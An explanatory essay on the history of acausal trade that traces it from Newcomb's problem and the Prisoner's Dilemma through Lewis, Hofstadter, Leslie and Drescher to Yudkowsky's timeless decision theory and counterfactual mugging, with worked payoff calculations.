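# The Origins of Acausal Trade: Drescher, Yudkowsky and Early LessWrong

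## The puzzles the idea grew from, 1969 to 2005

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each of two agents benefits the other because of what it predicts about the other, although they cannot communicate or affect each other. They might live in different eras, in regions of space too far apart for light to pass between them, or, in the most abstract versions, in different possible worlds. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, a reference page on the web forum where the idea took shape, traces it to the older question of how two players could cooperate without communicating in a game played only once, when each gains by cheating.

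### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. You may take two boxes or only the second. Box 1 holds $1,000, and Box 2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including yours, has already predicted what you will do. If it predicted that you would take only Box 2, it put the million there. If it predicted that you would take both, or leave the choice to chance by tossing a coin, for example, it left Box 2 empty. You know all of this when you choose.

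| | The being forecast one box | The being forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take Box 2 only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is that the million is already either in Box 2 or not, and nothing you do now will change that. In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Philosophers say that one option "dominates" another when it does better in every case, so taking both boxes dominates taking one.

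Causal decision theory, the rule that one should choose the act that causes the best expected results, leads to the same choice. Let *q* be your probability that the million is already in Box 2. Your act does not influence the forecast, so *q* is the same whichever act you consider. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *q*.

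Evidential decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Here the probability of finding the million does vary with the act, because your act is evidence of what the being foresaw. Nozick gave no figure for the being's accuracy, but suppose it is right 99% of the time:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

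The two rules conflict even if the being predicts only slightly better than a coin flip. If its accuracy is *p*, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever *p* × 1,000,000 is greater than *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000, which works out to *p* > 0.5005.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction between the two theories in print in 1978, building on a suggestion Robert Stalnaker had made in a 1972 letter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Nozick had already identified what divides them in a guest piece for Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column (*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, 1974). He described a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a hereditary disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The son would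 slightly prefer to be a scholar, but might reason that he should play baseball instead because choosing scholarship would be a bad sign about his genes. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice cannot change who his father is, even if it changes everybody's estimate. He was inclined to say the same of the boxes, though he admitted that a hard case is not settled merely by its resemblance to a clear one.

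The readers were less inclined to agree. Of the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while most of the rest rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two boxes. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

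One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the being has set up a situation that rewards irrationality, and that this is no argument for being irrational. Some concede that anyone who expects to meet such a being should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition will earn the million, but maintain that the act itself is still a mistake. This position is consistent but awkward, because it implies that you can rationally make yourself someone who chooses irrationally.

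### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. Two suspects in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

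A second story, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), is closer to trade. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each would rather have the other's. Each must decide whether to keep their own cap or give it away to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each ends up with 3; if both keep, each has 1. If Rose gives while Bill keeps, Bill has two caps, worth 4, and Rose has nothing. Bill therefore does better by keeping his cap whether Rose gives hers (4 against 3) or keeps it (1 against 0), and the same holds for Rose. Keeping ("defecting" in the usual jargon) dominates giving ("cooperating"), but if both follow the dominance argument, they miss a swap that both wanted.

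Bill and Rose would normally solve this with a contract, or by meeting to exchange the caps at the same moment. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without communication allows neither. For the swap to go through, Bill needs some other reason to give up his cap.

### Lewis: two Newcomb problems side by side

Such a reason might be that the other player is a lot like you. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis showed that this is the same argument as the one for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, did not accept that argument.

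He began by restating the prisoner's dilemma with the sums of money from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. The payoffs are the same as in the table above, with the columns relabelled "the other prisoner leaves the thousand" and "the other prisoner takes it". The remaining difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner's choice in the dilemma.

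Lewis closed that gap in stages. He argued that the forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot influence it. Nor does anyone have to make a forecast. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* justify a forecast of what you will do. The best example is simulation, in which a replica of you is put in a replica of your situation to see whether it takes its thousand. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, and for a prisoner that is the other prisoner.

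Another person is usually a poor replica, but the replica need not be very reliable. The two decision theories conflict as soon as its estimated reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For these sums the threshold is the 0.5005 already derived, so two prisoners who are only slightly more likely than chance to choose alike each face a Newcomb problem. Lewis also used this argument to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, pointing out that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

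Lewis held that people who would cooperate with a like-minded partner and people who would take one box from a reliable forecaster share "one opinion in two guises", and he rejected it. He would take the thousand, which he called "ratting", even if he were certain that his partner would decide exactly as he did, because his own decision would not affect his partner's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as arguing that the two puzzles differ significantly. But that dispute does little to undermine the point that mattered for later writers, that an ordinary person who reasons somewhat as you do can take the place of the superhuman forecaster.

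### Hofstadter's superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who then wrote a column for *Scientific American*, drew the conclusion Lewis had refused to draw. In his June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he imagined an oil trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Any of them may ask for a prize of one billion dollars by telegram. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets the billion. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The twenty do not know who the others are, may not try to find out, and may not agree to share.

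Hofstadter started from the premise that reasoning is universal. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a continent who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without having to communicate. Likewise, if correct reasoning leads one of the twenty thinkers to an answer, it leads the others to the same one. He called players "superrational" if they take this into account, take into account that the others do too, and so on. Each of them should then look for the answer that is best if all of them adopt it.

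Nobody wins the billion if all twenty players send a telegram, or if none do. But they can all follow the same randomizing rule, in which each player sends a telegram with probability *p*. The chance that exactly one of them sends a telegram is then 20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁹. This is largest when *p* = 1/20, where it equals 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Each player then has just under a 2% chance of winning.

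The rule works only if players keep to it even when the die comes up wrong for them. Such a player is tempted to cheat, because they have nothing to lose by sending the telegram anyway. Hofstadter answered that a player who would do so never really decided to abide by the die, and that the other nineteen, reasoning alike, would not have decided to either.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the superrational answer is simply to cooperate, and Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends for real money. Each sent in one move, C or D, which counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid both players $3 and mutual defection paid both $1. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Universal cooperation would have earned everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator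 $15. Hofstadter was dismayed, all the more because some of the cooperators had what he considered the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal.

The result does not refute Hofstadter, since superrationality is a claim about players who all know one another to be superrational, and his friends evidently were not. But it does show that the argument offers little to a player who is alone in accepting it, since any one of the six cooperators would have made $39 by defecting. A deeper difficulty is that a causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players will give the same answer and hold that the answer is D. Hofstadter got from "we will all choose alike" to "we will all choose C" by asking which uniform outcome each player would prefer, but people don't find the quotient of 507 and 13 by asking which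 number they would prefer. He called his solution "a benign circle of logic", but he also remarked that a player's confidence in being mirrored is equally justified with C or with D. The circle therefore leads to C only if players may choose on the basis of which outcome they prefer, and he and Lewis disagreed about whether they may.

### Leslie's double

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie addressed the disagreement directly in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, published in the journal *Mind* in January 1991. He imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a giant mirror. When he pushes a hand against it, he feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and fully deterministic, and on the other side stands his double, left and right reversed, who does whatever he does. If Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, a second bird dies in the other half of the universe.

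Leslie argued that by deciding to throw a stone, he can *ensure* that his double throws one too, although the double's own arm throws it. This is more than acquiring evidence that the double will throw. He called the relation "quasi-causing". The double equally quasi-causes him to throw, and quasi-causing can also run backwards in time. Suppose that Newcomb's forecaster works with a computer model of you that runs faster than you do. When you take both boxes, you quasi-cause the model to have taken both already, and the model's choice then causes, in the ordinary way, the forecaster to leave Box 2 empty. Leslie concluded that Lewis was wrong to say that the million would be there or not regardless of what you choose.

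Leslie's best argument against dominance replaces the replica with an actor who watches you and copies your moves, with an occasional slip. Your choice now causes the actor's. Defecting still gives a better outcome for each move the actor might make, yet anyone who defected for that reason would almost certainly lose the large prize. Dominance alone therefore cannot justify defecting; the argument also needs the premise that the two choices are independent. Lewis could accept this and answer that the independence required is causal. Leslie replied that quasi-causation guarantees results just as well, but he supported this mainly with vivid cases meant to get "one's intuitions running properly", and readers who do not share those intuitions will find little else to persuade them.

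Leslie saw that the idea needed a limit, or it would license the wild reasoning of Nozick's would-be baseball player. He said that two people with similar natures can quasi-cause each other's *behaviour*, but not the genes or upbringing that made them similar. Your taking up smoking does not give your twin a bad gene. This restriction gives the right verdict on the disease case, but Leslie stated it more than he derived it. Your act is evidence for both the gene and your twin's behaviour, and causes neither, yet he gave no general account of why you can quasi-cause only the behaviour.

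Leslie thought even imperfect likeness counted, and he applied the idea to elections. A Democrat who gets out of bed to vote may quasi-cause hundreds of similar Democrats to do the same. But Leslie noticed that some Republicans resemble the Democrat too, so his getting up will also bring them to the polls to vote Republican. Likeness makes people act alike, but that isn't enough for a trade, which requires them to serve each other's ends.

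None of these cases has both linked choices and parties with different goals who could help each other, as such a trade requires. In Lewis's, Hofstadter's and Leslie's cases, the choices are linked because the parties are copies or equals facing the same problem. Newcomb's being isn't a copy of you, but it wants nothing from you in return. Bill and Rose want different things and could each supply what the other lacks, but their choices to give aren't linked. Strangers with different goals would have to work out what the other wants, and each would need reason to think that the other's help depends on a forecast of its own help. LessWrong points out that Gary Drescher, who took up both puzzles in 2006, still relied on the agents being alike.

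## Drescher's case for cooperating without causing, 2006 to 2009

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist and independent scholar, came to both puzzles through his work on free will. His book *Good and Real* (MIT Press, 2006) defends the view that people are machines in a deterministic universe, and its last third is about what room that leaves for choice and ethics. Drescher gave a shorter version of the argument in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He warned his audience that he had no precise theory. He offered a handful of test cases and a view about the answers a successful theory would have to give in them.

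### Choosing in a deterministic world

A computer program could run a virtual world of intelligent creatures, with its starting conditions and rules determining everything that happens there. A creature standing between some fruit and a cliff might work out that it would get the fruit if it went right and fall if it went left, and so go right. Drescher held that choosing is just this kind of calculation. Tom Clark, in *Good and Real* (2006), a review that shares the book's title, quotes his definition from page 192: "choice is a process of examining assertions about what would be the case" under each action, and then selecting an action by preference. Drescher thought it a non sequitur to say that the creature didn't really choose because the outcome was predetermined, just as it would be to say that a motor didn't really exert force because its motion was predetermined.

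A LessWrong commenter argued that Drescher made a logical error in calling such outcomes unalterable. Determinism rules out the combination of these laws, this past and a different action, but it doesn't follow that the different action is impossible in itself. Drescher's main argument survives, as the commenter thought, because it requires only that choice and determinism be compatible.

The creature never goes left, but to stay off the cliff it has to consider what would happen if it did. Its choice therefore depends on what Drescher called the "would be-if" relation, which links an action to what would be the case if one took it. Drescher's next example is meant to show that this relation need not be causal, although people usually assume it is.

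Drescher imagines a property P of the whole state of the universe at a moment. A state has P if the laws of physics, applied to that state, imply that Drescher's right hand is up exactly a billion years later. If he wants, on a whim, the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his hand. This doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, since causes come before their effects. But in a deterministic universe he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand. If he wanted P to have held but kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would be making the fatalist's mistake and giving up something he could have had.

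The hand example matters because other things can depend on facts like P, though it can look like a verbal trick because P is little more than a roundabout description of where the hand is now. In Drescher's telling of Newcomb's problem, the being takes a detailed snapshot of you and your surroundings and simulates what you will do. You take one box if and only if the snapshot was of a state that leads to your taking one box. That state also determines, by ordinary causation, whether the being puts the million in the box. Anyone who accepts the hand example and still takes both boxes needs to explain which of these steps is wrong.

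David Lewis's account of counterfactuals provides an answer. On this account, if you had acted differently, the past would have been the same until just before you acted, and a slight exception to the laws of nature would have let you do it. P would therefore have been the same even if Drescher had moved his hand differently. Drescher instead kept the laws fixed and let the past vary. No observation can decide between the two approaches, because nobody observes the action that wasn't taken. Drescher held that Lewis's account, and a more recent one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, may serve other purposes but are not necessarily the right ones for making choices.

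Drescher's main reason for taking one box was that one-boxers do better. He used the example of an exam that gives points only for wrong answers to address the objection that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrationality. A student who doesn't know the exam is rigged can fairly complain about the result. But in Newcomb's problem, you know before you choose how the being fills the box, so you can take that into account.

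### Crossing the street, and a million in plain sight

Drescher described the book's approach as "a modified evidentialist theory". One of the book's examples, about crossing a street, shows why evidential decision theory needs modifying. Suppose you have never stepped in front of a moving car. Your stepping into the road would then be excellent evidence that no car is coming, but it would be mad to step out for that reason. The LessWrong post *“Fake Options” in Newcomb's Problem* adapts the example to criticise some one-boxers. They rule out two of the problem's four outcomes as "not possible" because the predictor has been right 100 times out of 100, and a pedestrian could use the same reasoning to rule out being run over.

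The two cases differ, however, in what happens when you rely on the record. You have crossed safely because you looked at the traffic, and your record would soon end if you relied on it instead of looking. The simulation in Newcomb's problem includes all your reasoning, even your reasoning about the simulation, so it stays accurate when you rely on its record. A theory of "would be-if" has to distinguish links that still hold when you rely on them from links that don't. Drescher's examples show more clearly why such a theory is needed than how it would work.

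His version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes departs further from evidential decision theory. The predictor simulates what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the larger box. It puts the million there if you would take only that box, and leaves the box empty if you would take both. You then walk in, see the million, and must decide whether to leave behind the thousand dollars in the smaller box.

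Drescher said that you should take only the larger box. If you were to take both, the larger one would not contain a million, "even though in fact it does". Only people who accept this reasoning ever see the million. He admitted that the conclusion was too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk.

An evidential decision theorist has no reason to agree. Once you can see the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the larger box is empty, so the usual evidential argument for one-boxing no longer applies. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, therefore lists followers of both causal and evidential decision theory among the people who end up poor.

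If you can see the contents of the box, you also learn what the predictor foresaw, so simulating you could require modeling your reaction to the simulation's own result. This problem doesn't arise with an opaque box. Drescher avoided the regress in the transparent version by having the predictor simulate only your response to a full box. But you can still learn other things from a full box. In an example from Arbital, you resolve to take one box only if the stock market rises that day. If you then see a full box, you know the market will rise and can borrow money to bet on it. That forecast could easily be worth more than the million.

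The argument that one-boxers end up richer is also weaker here than it sounds. A two-boxer can agree that being disposed to leave the thousand makes people richer, and still point out that once you can see the million, you would lose nothing by taking both boxes. Drescher has to answer that you wouldn't be seeing the million if you were going to take both. That is true, but it doesn't explain why your present choice should serve a goal you have already achieved. That explanation requires accepting the hand example in full.

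### Cooperating with someone who reasons as you do

Drescher then turned to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is no predictor. These were his payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $99 each | You get $0, the other gets $100 |
| You defect | You get $100, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

Each player cares only about their own expected payoff in this one game. Both reason well enough to find the correct answer, and each knows this about the other. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player only one dollar more than cooperating.

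Drescher, like Hofstadter, compared the players to two people doing the same sum. If you solved the problem correctly and cooperated, then cooperating would be what correct solvers do, and the other player would cooperate too. Drescher concluded that you should cooperate for the sake of the other player's cooperation, even though you can't cause it.

The comparison is open to the same objection as Hofstadter's, that preferences have no place in arithmetic, but Drescher's account of choice gives him a better reply. On that account, choosing is also a calculation, but one that has preferences among its inputs. Its result can be fixed in advance and still depend on what the chooser wants, as the creature's move towards the fruit does. If a fixed result made it illegitimate to choose by preference, no one in a deterministic universe could choose anything. This answers the charge that superrational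 players confuse a choice with a fact they have to discover. It doesn't refute Lewis, who would say that the preferences should concern only what one's act causes.

In the book, Drescher called this reason for cooperating "subjunctive reciprocity", meaning that if I were to cooperate, others in my position would too, though I do not cause them to. He called the motive behind it "acausal self-interest", and the adjective later became part of the term "acausal trade". The motive is still self-interest because each player cooperates to get the $99.

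Real people are not perfect reasoners who know one another to be perfect reasoners. Drescher hoped that a weaker "would be-if" relation between their choices would still be enough to justify cooperating, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment and left the question open. A calculation with his payoffs, offered here only as an illustration, shows how weak the relation could be. Suppose that the other player would make the same move as you with probability *q*, whichever move you made:

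- Cooperating is worth *q* × $99 + (1 − *q*) × $0 = 99*q* dollars.
- Defecting is worth *q* × $1 + (1 − *q*) × $100 = 100 − 99*q* dollars.

Cooperating has the higher expected value when 198*q* > 100, so *q* must exceed about 0.505. At *q* = 0.6, cooperating is worth $59.40 and defecting $40.60. The threshold is low because Drescher chose payoffs in which a defector gains only a dollar. With the payoffs that Hofstadter offered his friends ($3, $1, $5 and nothing), *q* would have to exceed 5/7, or about 0.71.

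You can't estimate *q* by counting how often people make the same move, because that count doesn't measure how much your choice changes the probability that the other player cooperates, in Drescher's sense of "would be if". Six of Hofstadter's twenty friends cooperated. Suppose you face a stranger who will cooperate with probability 0.3 *whatever you do*. Cooperating is then worth $29.70 and defecting $30.70, so defecting is better by exactly one dollar, as the dominance argument implies. With Drescher's payoffs, cooperating is worth more if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 1/99, or just over one percentage point. The calculation doesn't establish whether the true difference is larger than that or zero. A causal decision theorist says that it is always zero when the players are causally isolated.

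### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the golden rule

Two people rarely face each other in perfectly symmetrical positions. Drescher thought the argument would apply more widely without the assumption that the person you help is the person who helps you. Your decision whether to help one person may be symmetrical to a different person's decision whether to help you.

Suppose a stranger returned your lost wallet last year, and today you find somebody else's. The stranger will never learn what you do with it, and you already have your own wallet back. On Drescher's view, you may still have a self-interested reason to return this one. If people in your position kept the wallets they found, the stranger would have kept yours. This is the transparent-box problem again, with the stranger's good deed in place of the visible million. Anyone who would take both boxes there will reject this reason for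 returning the wallet, though they may have others.

Drescher noted the resemblance to the golden rule and to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, under which people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In his everyday terms, a person acting from causal self-interest asks, "What's in it for me?", while a person acting from acausal self-interest asks, "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" Parents often ask children the second question, usually without presenting it as a matter of self-interest. Clark observed that, unlike Kant, Drescher posited nothing beyond physical space-time and goal-seeking machines to support the rule.

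Drescher's argument is less secure when applied to strangers than when applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where he stipulated that both players are solving the same problem. With two people who each find a wallet, somebody has to decide which similarities count. They may differ in how much they need the money, how likely they are to get caught, and whether they have ever heard of subjunctive reciprocity. The argument supports generosity only to the extent that the two decisions depend on each other, and nobody had a way to measure that dependence.

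### How readers received the argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett praised the book on its jacket, and a LessWrong commenter called it "practically Less Wrong in book form". But it drew few reviews and almost no academic citations, and its sympathetic reviewers had trouble with this part. According to Clark, Drescher tried to make it intuitive, or at least logically transparent, that one can act for the sake of what is already the case, but Clark found it neither on a first reading.

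The blogger Peter McCluskey put the difficulty more sharply in another review titled *Good and Real* (2009). Drescher's subjunctive relation is supposed to lie between causation and correlation. McCluskey agreed with Drescher's conclusions, but he couldn't see why anyone should treat the relation as more than a correlation unless it was equivalent to a causal one. He preferred to say that taking one box *causes* the money to be there. He thought an adequate concept of choice would allow for the gap between when people make a choice and when they notice that it has become irrevocable.

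McCluskey thought that Drescher came close to this answer when discussing Kavka's toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, someone will pay you a fortune if you intend tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. If the real choice happens tonight, the payment is an ordinary effect of it. The same reasoning works fairly well for Newcomb's problem, since whatever in you settles the choice may already be there when the being examines you. It is harder to apply to two prisoners who have never met, because neither did anything earlier that affected the other. McCluskey accepted that superrationality would need "counterintuitive types of causality", and there he and Drescher may disagree mainly about what to call the relation.

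Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent LessWrong contributor, had the same trouble understanding the subjunctive relation. Dai was also concerned that neither evidential nor causal decision theorists had seen a need to answer Drescher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, was not at all concerned about that, but he agreed that Drescher seemed to be making partial progress towards a solution and had not yet defined the relation properly.

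Dai also objected that Newcomb's problem and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma give the parties different incentives, which he thought might be "a fatal flaw". The being in Newcomb's problem gains nothing by misleading you, and the set-up guarantees that you can't fool it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player would do best by convincing you that your choices are linked and then defecting. You would therefore have to check that the link is real, and if that takes more effort than cooperation is worth, you will not cooperate. Lewis had shown that the two problems share a structure if the other player is a good enough replica of you, but Dai argued that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the other player has a motive to choose differently from you.

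Yudkowsky accepted that the incentives differ and that this could complicate the logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggested that deciding to look for a way to defect could itself count as defecting, or as defecting with some probability. If you start looking for an exception, a player who reasons as you do will start looking too. This is a good reply for Drescher's idealised players, who know that they are alike. It helps much less when you face a stranger, because you first need to find out whether the stranger reasons as you do.

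Yudkowsky's own complaint, after long conversations with Drescher, was that Drescher was trying to derive "way too much 'ought'" from timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of choice, and even thought that it yields morality itself. The complaint has some merit, because a theory of choice is a guide to pursuing the goals people already have, and Drescher's argument gives a selfish person reasons to help only where someone else's help is linked to theirs. Most people would say that they should return the wallet even if no one else's decision depended on theirs.

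Drescher also came to have doubts. According to Dai, Drescher told him he now considered both the decision theory in *Good and Real* and his own newer "meta-circular" approach inadequate, and was starting again from a fresh perspective. His doubts concerned the theory underlying his examples. He had already said in his 2009 talk that this theory was missing, and that work by Yudkowsky and others might be converging on something more rigorous.

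The people who cooperate in Drescher's examples face the same kind of decision, reason about it alike, and know that the other party exists. He did not propose a trade between unlike agents. Near the end of *Good and Real*, he argued that other possible universes are as real as this one, but he did not suggest bargaining with anyone in them.

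## Timeless and updateless decision theory, 2008 to 2010

Drescher had left open what links two choices when neither causes the other. Yudkowsky answered that both result from the same computation. He led up to this answer in two blog posts from 2008. One, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, argued that people should judge a way of choosing by its results, not by how reasonable it sounds. Its predictor, Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy, became the standard near-perfect predictor in LessWrong thought experiments.

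*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* removes the sympathy that human players usually feel for each other. Humanity plays against a paperclip maximizer, an AI from another dimension whose only goal is more paperclips. If both cooperate, two billion people survive a disease and the AI gets two paperclips. If both defect, one billion people survive and the AI gets one paperclip. If only one side defects, it gets three billion survivors or three paperclips, and the other side gets none. The two have never dealt with each other and never will again. Neither cares about the other's payoff, so any reason to cooperate has to come from its own goals.

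### Two calculators

Yudkowsky summarized his theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (August 2009), after Dai complained that people had wasted time guessing what it was. He started from causal graphs, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain fact and arrows run from causes to effects. Judea Pearl and others had worked out rules for reasoning with them. One rule covers two facts, neither of which causes the other. If you know everything about their common causes and haven't observed any common effect, learning one fact shouldn't change how likely you think the other is.

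Suppose a factory on Earth makes two calculators, sets both to compute 123 × 456, and sends one to Mars and one to Venus. You inspected every transistor in both before they left, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. According to the rule, you shouldn't be able to infer this, because you already knew everything about their common physical origin. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node, for the unknown result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.

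Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a long paper that developed the summary, used bets to show what goes wrong without this node. In one example, a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both computing 678 × 987. You know only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you consider them equally likely. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second, so a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. But no sensible person would pay even ten cents for it, because both calculators are doing the same computation.

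Yudkowsky said only that our uncertainty about a computation behaves *like* uncertainty about a cause, which doesn't require numbers to act on calculators from a separate realm. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, for example, we would trust the majority and suspect a fault in the third.

### Setting the output

A decision can also be the result of a computation that runs in several places. If Omega predicts you by running an exact copy of you, your choice and the copy's choice are like the two displays. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of the computation you carry out, wherever it is carried out. The formula in *Ingredients*, with single letters in place of some of its words, is:

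Choose the *A* that maximizes Σ *U*(*O*) × *P*(*C* = *A* □→ *O* | *R*)

- *A* is one of the available actions, and *O* is one of the possible outcomes.
- Σ means that you add up the expression that follows it for every possible outcome.
- *U*(*O*) is the utility of an outcome, a number for how much you want it.
- *C* is "this computation", the one that is working out the formula.
- □→ means "if the first thing were so, the second would be".
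- *R* is what you know about the rest of the universe, and the bar before it means "given".
- *P* is the probability, given *R*, that *O* would happen if *C* had the output *A*.

To find that probability, you set the node for *C* to *A*, ignore whatever would normally determine it, and follow the arrows leading away from it. Causal decision theory does much the same with the node for your *physical act*. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's simulation is downstream of the computation but not of your physical act. A causal agent therefore treats the simulation as fixed and takes both boxes, while a timeless agent takes one.

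A timeless agent still avoids the mistake of Nozick's would-be baseball player. In the paper's version of that case, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses, while chewing gum helps protect them. Of the people with the gene, 89% die if they chew and 99% if they don't; without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Choosing to chew is evidence that you have the gene, but your genes don't depend on your decision, so you should chew. Asking what depends on your decision is the general rule that Leslie lacked when he said that you can quasi-cause your twin's behaviour but not the gene you share.

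In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program, each copy wants points only for itself. Mutual cooperation gives each copy 5 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Causal agents follow the dominance argument, so both copies defect and get 1. A timeless agent chooses the output of the program that both copies share, which gives each copy 5 for "cooperate" and 1 for "defect", so it cooperates.

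Copies are the easy case, and Drescher pointed out that if he played against Yudkowsky, any computation they shared would have to be abstract enough to leave out whose points each of them wanted. He therefore preferred to reason that if he were to cooperate, Yudkowsky would too, without identifying himself with the computation. He thought this was the same theory worded differently, but it comes closer to what a trade between strangers needs, because the two parties can remain different people with different aims.

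### What "timeless" means

Yudkowsky thought we should say that decisions *determine* outcomes, rather than that they *change* the future. In his view the future is as settled as the past, and our decisions are part of what settles it. He discussed a version of Newcomb's problem from Gardner's column in which you win the million if a large number written on a piece of paper is prime. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that we cannot change our own decisions either.

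A timeless agent often doesn't need to bind itself in advance. In a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver who is excellent at reading faces stops. The driver will take the agent to town only if he expects it to pay him $100 once it is there. Both are entirely selfish, and nobody can enforce the deal. A causal agent would have no reason to pay once in town, and the driver can foresee this, so he leaves it in the desert. A timeless agent would reason in town that if it were the kind of agent that didn't pay, the driver would have left it behind, so it would pay. The driver can foresee this too, so he takes it to town.

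Yudkowsky admitted that no experiment could show which decision theory is right, and argued instead that an agent using causal decision theory would want to abandon it. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (August 2009), he imagined such an agent rewriting its own program at 7 a.m. The new program would follow a strange rule, taking one box from any predictor that examined the agent after 7 but both boxes from one that had examined it earlier.

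His paper adds a case in which a causal agent would pay to stay ignorant. The predictor usually decides in advance whether to fill the box, but in 10% of cases it waits to see what the agent takes. A causal agent who doesn't know which case it is in takes one box, because doing so has a 10% chance of causing the million to appear, and it gets $1,000,000 every time. If a friend tells the agent beforehand which case it is in, it will take both boxes in the other 90% of cases and get only $1,000, which lowers its average winnings by about $900,000.

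Some two-boxers had already conceded that their disposition is costly, and defended only the act of taking both boxes. They can also accept that an onlooker should use the extra node when betting on the boxes, yet refuse to use it in making their own choice. Yudkowsky conceded that drawing such graphs does not commit anyone to his decision rule. Drescher worried that the theory was "effectively postulating the favored answer" by altering every instance of the computation together. The calculator example addresses that worry fairly well for exact copies, but Drescher thought the problem became more serious when the similarity was only approximate.

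*Ingredients* listed approximate similarity between computations as one of the theory's gaps. Yudkowsky had no general way to draw the graph when computations reason about each other but do not simulate each other exactly. The 2010 paper also deferred the full algorithm and never gave it.

### Paying after you have lost

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, posted a puzzle he called counterfactual mugging, which TDT didn't solve. Omega, which you know to be honest, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed tails. It asks you for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

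Before the toss, the expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the expected value of refusing is zero. Anyone who could commit beforehand would therefore commit to paying. But an agent that updates on what it sees now gives heads a probability of zero, so it refuses because paying would cost $100 and gain it nothing.

Timeless agents also refuse to pay. In Parfit's desert, the agent had already received the ride, which depended on its decision to pay. Here the reward belongs to a course of events that didn't happen, which a timeless agent has already ruled out. Yudkowsky thought paying was the only answer an agent would be content with on reflection, but he said that summer that he had no general theory that led to it.

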